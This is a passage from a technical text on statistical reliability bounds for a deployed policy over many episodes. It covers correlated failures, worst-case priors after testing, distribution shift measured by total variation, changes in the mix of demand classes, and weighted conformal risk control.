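The inequality uses the same split between true and false certificates as the combined bound. For m = 100, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the limit is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0952 ≈ 0.14.

If the operator treated the 100 episodes as independent, each failing with probability equal to the combined bound of 0.05095, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.94905^100, or about 0.995. This calculation applies the 5% doubt about the certificate separately to each episode, but the operator has only one policy, and its certificate is either true or false for all 100 episodes.

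Suppose 100,000 teams each run 100 episodes. In the worst case, 5,000 of them have policies that fail every time, which produces 500,000 failures. The other 95,000 teams have about 9,500 failures between them. The average is 5.1 failures per team, but about 86,000 teams have none.

| Episodes | Expected failures, at most | At least one failure, at most | Same, treating episodes as independent at the combined bound |
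|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.059 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.14 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 0.65 | practically 1 |

Multiplying the combined bounds overstates the chance of any failure, but understates the chance of several. The chance that two given episodes both fail is

E[V²] ≤ δ + (1 − δ)ε² ≈ 0.05,

compared with 0.05095², or 0.0026, for independent episodes. The chance that all 100 fail can also reach 0.05, while multiplication gives about 10⁻¹²⁹. This matters most to someone who runs many copies of a policy at once and relies on some of them to keep working.

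In the worst case, once an operator has seen one failure, the next episode has a 98% chance of failing too. Stopping after the first failure would reduce the expected number of failures in 100 episodes from 5.1 to 0.14. This only helps if the episodes run one after another and the first failure is survivable.

Exchanging ε and δ changes the limit on risk over many episodes. Going from ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 to ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001 keeps the limit for one episode at 0.05095, but raises the limit on the chance of any failure in 100 episodes from 0.14 to 0.994. Over m episodes, δ counts only once while ε counts up to m times, so an operator planning a long deployment needs a much smaller ε.

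Episodes may also share conditions, such as a storm that affects every robot in a fleet. They are then dependent even when the policy is fixed, and (1 − V)^m is no longer the chance of getting through all of them. The union bound still limits the chance of any failure to mV, which gives

δ + (1 − δ) · mε = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

This is barely above 0.14. A shared storm would usually lower the chance of at least one failure, because it would make failures happen together, on fewer occasions. The union bound is exact only if failures never coincide. Suppose the policy fails on one unknown route out of 1,000, and 100 robots take 100 different routes chosen at random. Each robot fails with probability 0.001, and no two can both fail, so the chance that one of them fails is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

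The test record again gives a tighter limit than ε and δ alone. A fixed policy passes n independent test episodes and then fails at least once in the next m with probability at most

(n / (n + m))^(n/m) · m / (n + m).

A test of 2,995 episodes with no failures is enough to meet a failure threshold of ε = 0.001 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). For that test and a deployment of m = 100 episodes, this formula gives an upper limit of 0.012, about a twelfth of 0.14. If the deployment is as long as the test, the upper limit is one quarter.

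### Bishop and colleagues' warning

Bishop and colleagues say it is incorrect to estimate the chance of surviving m future demands as (1 − y*)^m, where y* is the combined bound. They recommend instead finding the prior that minimizes E[(1 − P)^m], where P is the unknown probability of failure on demand.

The simple estimate is nevertheless safe. The function (1 − p)^m curves upwards, and for such functions Jensen's inequality makes the average of the function at least as large as the function of the average:

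E[(1 − P)^m] ≥ (1 − E[P])^m ≥ (1 − y*)^m.

The formula therefore never overstates the chance of survival, but it can greatly understate it. In the example with 100 episodes, it gives 0.005, while the exact worst case is 0.95 × 0.999^100, or about 0.86. Before any testing, the same two-point prior gives the worst case for every m, because a higher P always reduces the chance of survival.

The warning matters after testing, because the worst prior then depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. In the earlier example, the assessor has 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005 and then sees 50 clean demands. The most damaging pfd for the other 1% is about 0.02 for the next demand, but about 0.011 for the next 100. A system with a pfd of 0.011 is more likely to have survived the test than one with a pfd of 0.02, and 100 demands still give it many chances to fail.

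| Method | Chance of at least one failure in the next 100 demands |
|---|---|
| worst prior for the next demand | 0.0518 |
| worst prior for the next 100 demands | 0.0525 |
| Jensen's inequality | 0.0557 |

The prior that gives the highest failure risk for the next demand slightly understates the worst-case risk over several demands, so reusing it isn't conservative. It is still safe to take the worst-case probability of surviving one demand and raise it to the power of the number of future demands. After 50 demands without a failure, the result is close to the exact answer.

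*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows that a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to overly optimistic conclusions. Suppose we assume that a system is either fault-free or certain to fail on every demand. This assumption looks very cautious before testing, but under it a single success proves that the system is fault-free.

Their method instead uses the prior that gives the lowest chance of survival, and the assessor has to state only the probability that the system has no faults. If that probability is 50% and a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure, the worst-case chance of another year without failure is 83%, provided the fleet stays the same size. If the probability is 90%, the worst-case chance is 97%. For a protection system with a 90% prior probability of being fault-free, 1,000 clean tests and an expected 100 demands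 over its lifetime, Strigini and Povyakalo report a survival chance of more than 95%, and their formula gives 99.6%.

As the deployment grows much longer than the test, the worst-case chance of survival falls toward the prior probability that the system is fault-free, but never below it. For a system that will face 10,000 independent demands, 90% confidence that it is fault-free is therefore about as useful as knowing that its probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁵.

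### When the next episode comes from another distribution

The combined bound needs an extra term if, given the data, the next episode no longer fails with probability V.

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let it measure how far the distribution of the next episode, given the data, is from the one that defines V. Failure is one possible event, so

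P(F | D) ≤ V + d.

If this holds for every data set, a policy with a true certificate fails with probability at most ε + d. The limit for a policy with a false certificate was already 1. As long as ε + d is at most 1, the bound becomes

P(F) ≤ δ + (1 − δ)(ε + d) = ε + δ − εδ + (1 − δ)d.

In the running example, d = 0.02 raises the bound from 0.0595 to 0.0785. This happens if 2% of episodes move from conditions where the policy never fails to an icy road where it always fails. If the team knows only that the joint distribution of the data and the next episode is within d of the independent case, the bound is 0.0595 plus the full d, or 0.0795.

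Small changes at each step can add up over an episode. If the next state's distribution can shift by 0.001 at every step, d can reach 1 − 0.999^200, or about 0.18, over 200 steps. The combined bound for the running example would then be about 0.23.

Dependence on the test data can be much worse than a change in the weather. Suppose an attacker reads the test record, works out which conditions make the policy fail, and creates one of them. Even if the policy fails in only 1% of episodes under normal conditions, the next episode is certain to fail. The distance is then at least 0.99, and the guarantee gives no protection.

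*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding rule for graded losses. If a quantity always lies between A and B, moving to a distribution at distance d changes its average by at most (B − A)d. When the loss in an episode ranges from 0 to 1,000, a distance of 0.02 can add 20 to the expected loss, so a policy certified at 25 could average 45.

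### Changes in the mix of demands

The total variation bound allows the policy to fail in every episode that the change affects. Tests under those conditions can rule this out. Bishop and Povyakalo study a protection system that faces several classes of demand, such as different types of reactor incident. Let p̂ᵢ be the share of class i in the test and pᵢ its share in operation. After N clean tests, the upper confidence limit on the pfd is approximately

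(ln(1/δ) / N) · max(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ).

The class whose share grows by the largest factor determines the result, because its tests may be too few to reveal a weakness.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests cover five classes of demand, and only six of them fall in the rarest class. If the demands in operation have the same mix as the tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.001. If a tenth of all demands then moves from the most common class to the rarest, the rarest class's share grows from 0.002 to 0.102, which is 51 times as large. The formula multiplies the original limit by this ratio and gives 0.051, while an exact calculation gives 0.040. An assessor who knew only that a tenth of demands had moved (d = 0.1), but not between which classes, would have to add 0.1 to the original limit and use 0.101.

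The combined bound rises less sharply, from 0.051 to 0.088, because the 5% doubt already made up most of it.

A modest number of extra tests can prevent most of this increase. Adding 300 clean tests of the rarest class would lower the limit from 0.040 to 0.0022. Adding 300 to each of the five classes would keep it at 0.001, no matter which class grew by up to 0.1. The second option needs 1,500 more tests, a 50% increase over the original 3,000.

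Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests for each very rare class. With 50 such classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds no more than 250 tests to the 4,600 that support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. But the minimum protects against only small changes in how often these classes occur. Five tests are about 0.1% of 4,600, so if one of these classes grew to more than that share of demands, the limit on the pfd would rise.

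A team can test a robot's policy by class in the same way, for instance with separate minimums for rain, ice and darkness, but it has to know the classes. If a hazard never appeared in the test, its share there is zero and the ratio is infinite. The team must then assume that the policy fails whenever the hazard appears, which gives the total variation bound again.

### Conformal methods without exchangeability

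To bound the average risk of the next episode, standard conformal methods assume that the old and new episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. A robot whose brakes are wearing out violates this assumption because its later episodes are riskier.

Farinhas and colleagues give each recorded episode a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Recent episodes can receive more weight than old ones. The method then picks the least cautious setting λ (here the adjustable setting, not the dependence between failures) that satisfies

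(w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control. Let Dᵢ be the total variation distance between the full sequence of episodes and the same sequence with episode i and the new one swapped. If more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss is at most

α + (B − A) · (w₁D₁ + … + wₙDₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

If the episodes are exchangeable, every Dᵢ is zero and the extra term disappears. If they are independent but their distributions change, Dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distribution of episode i and that of the new episode. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that these distances are usually unknown, so a team has to justify an upper limit on them from what it knows about the system.

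Down-weighting old data limits how small a risk can be certified. In one simulation, Farinhas and colleagues reduce the weight by 1% for each step into the past. The weights then never add up to more than 99, however long the record, so the allowance for a worst-case next episode is at least 1/100 when the loss is either 0 or 1. Certifying a risk of 0.001 requires the weights to fall by no more than 0.1% per episode, which gives old episodes more influence and makes the extra term larger.

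Suppose the distribution of episodes can move by at most η with each new episode. Even with an unlimited record and the best rate of forgetting, the bound can't be lower than about 2√(2η). A bound of 0.001 therefore requires an η of at most about one in eight million. If the distribution changes faster than that, the team would need better evidence about which conditions have changed and how the policy behaves in them.
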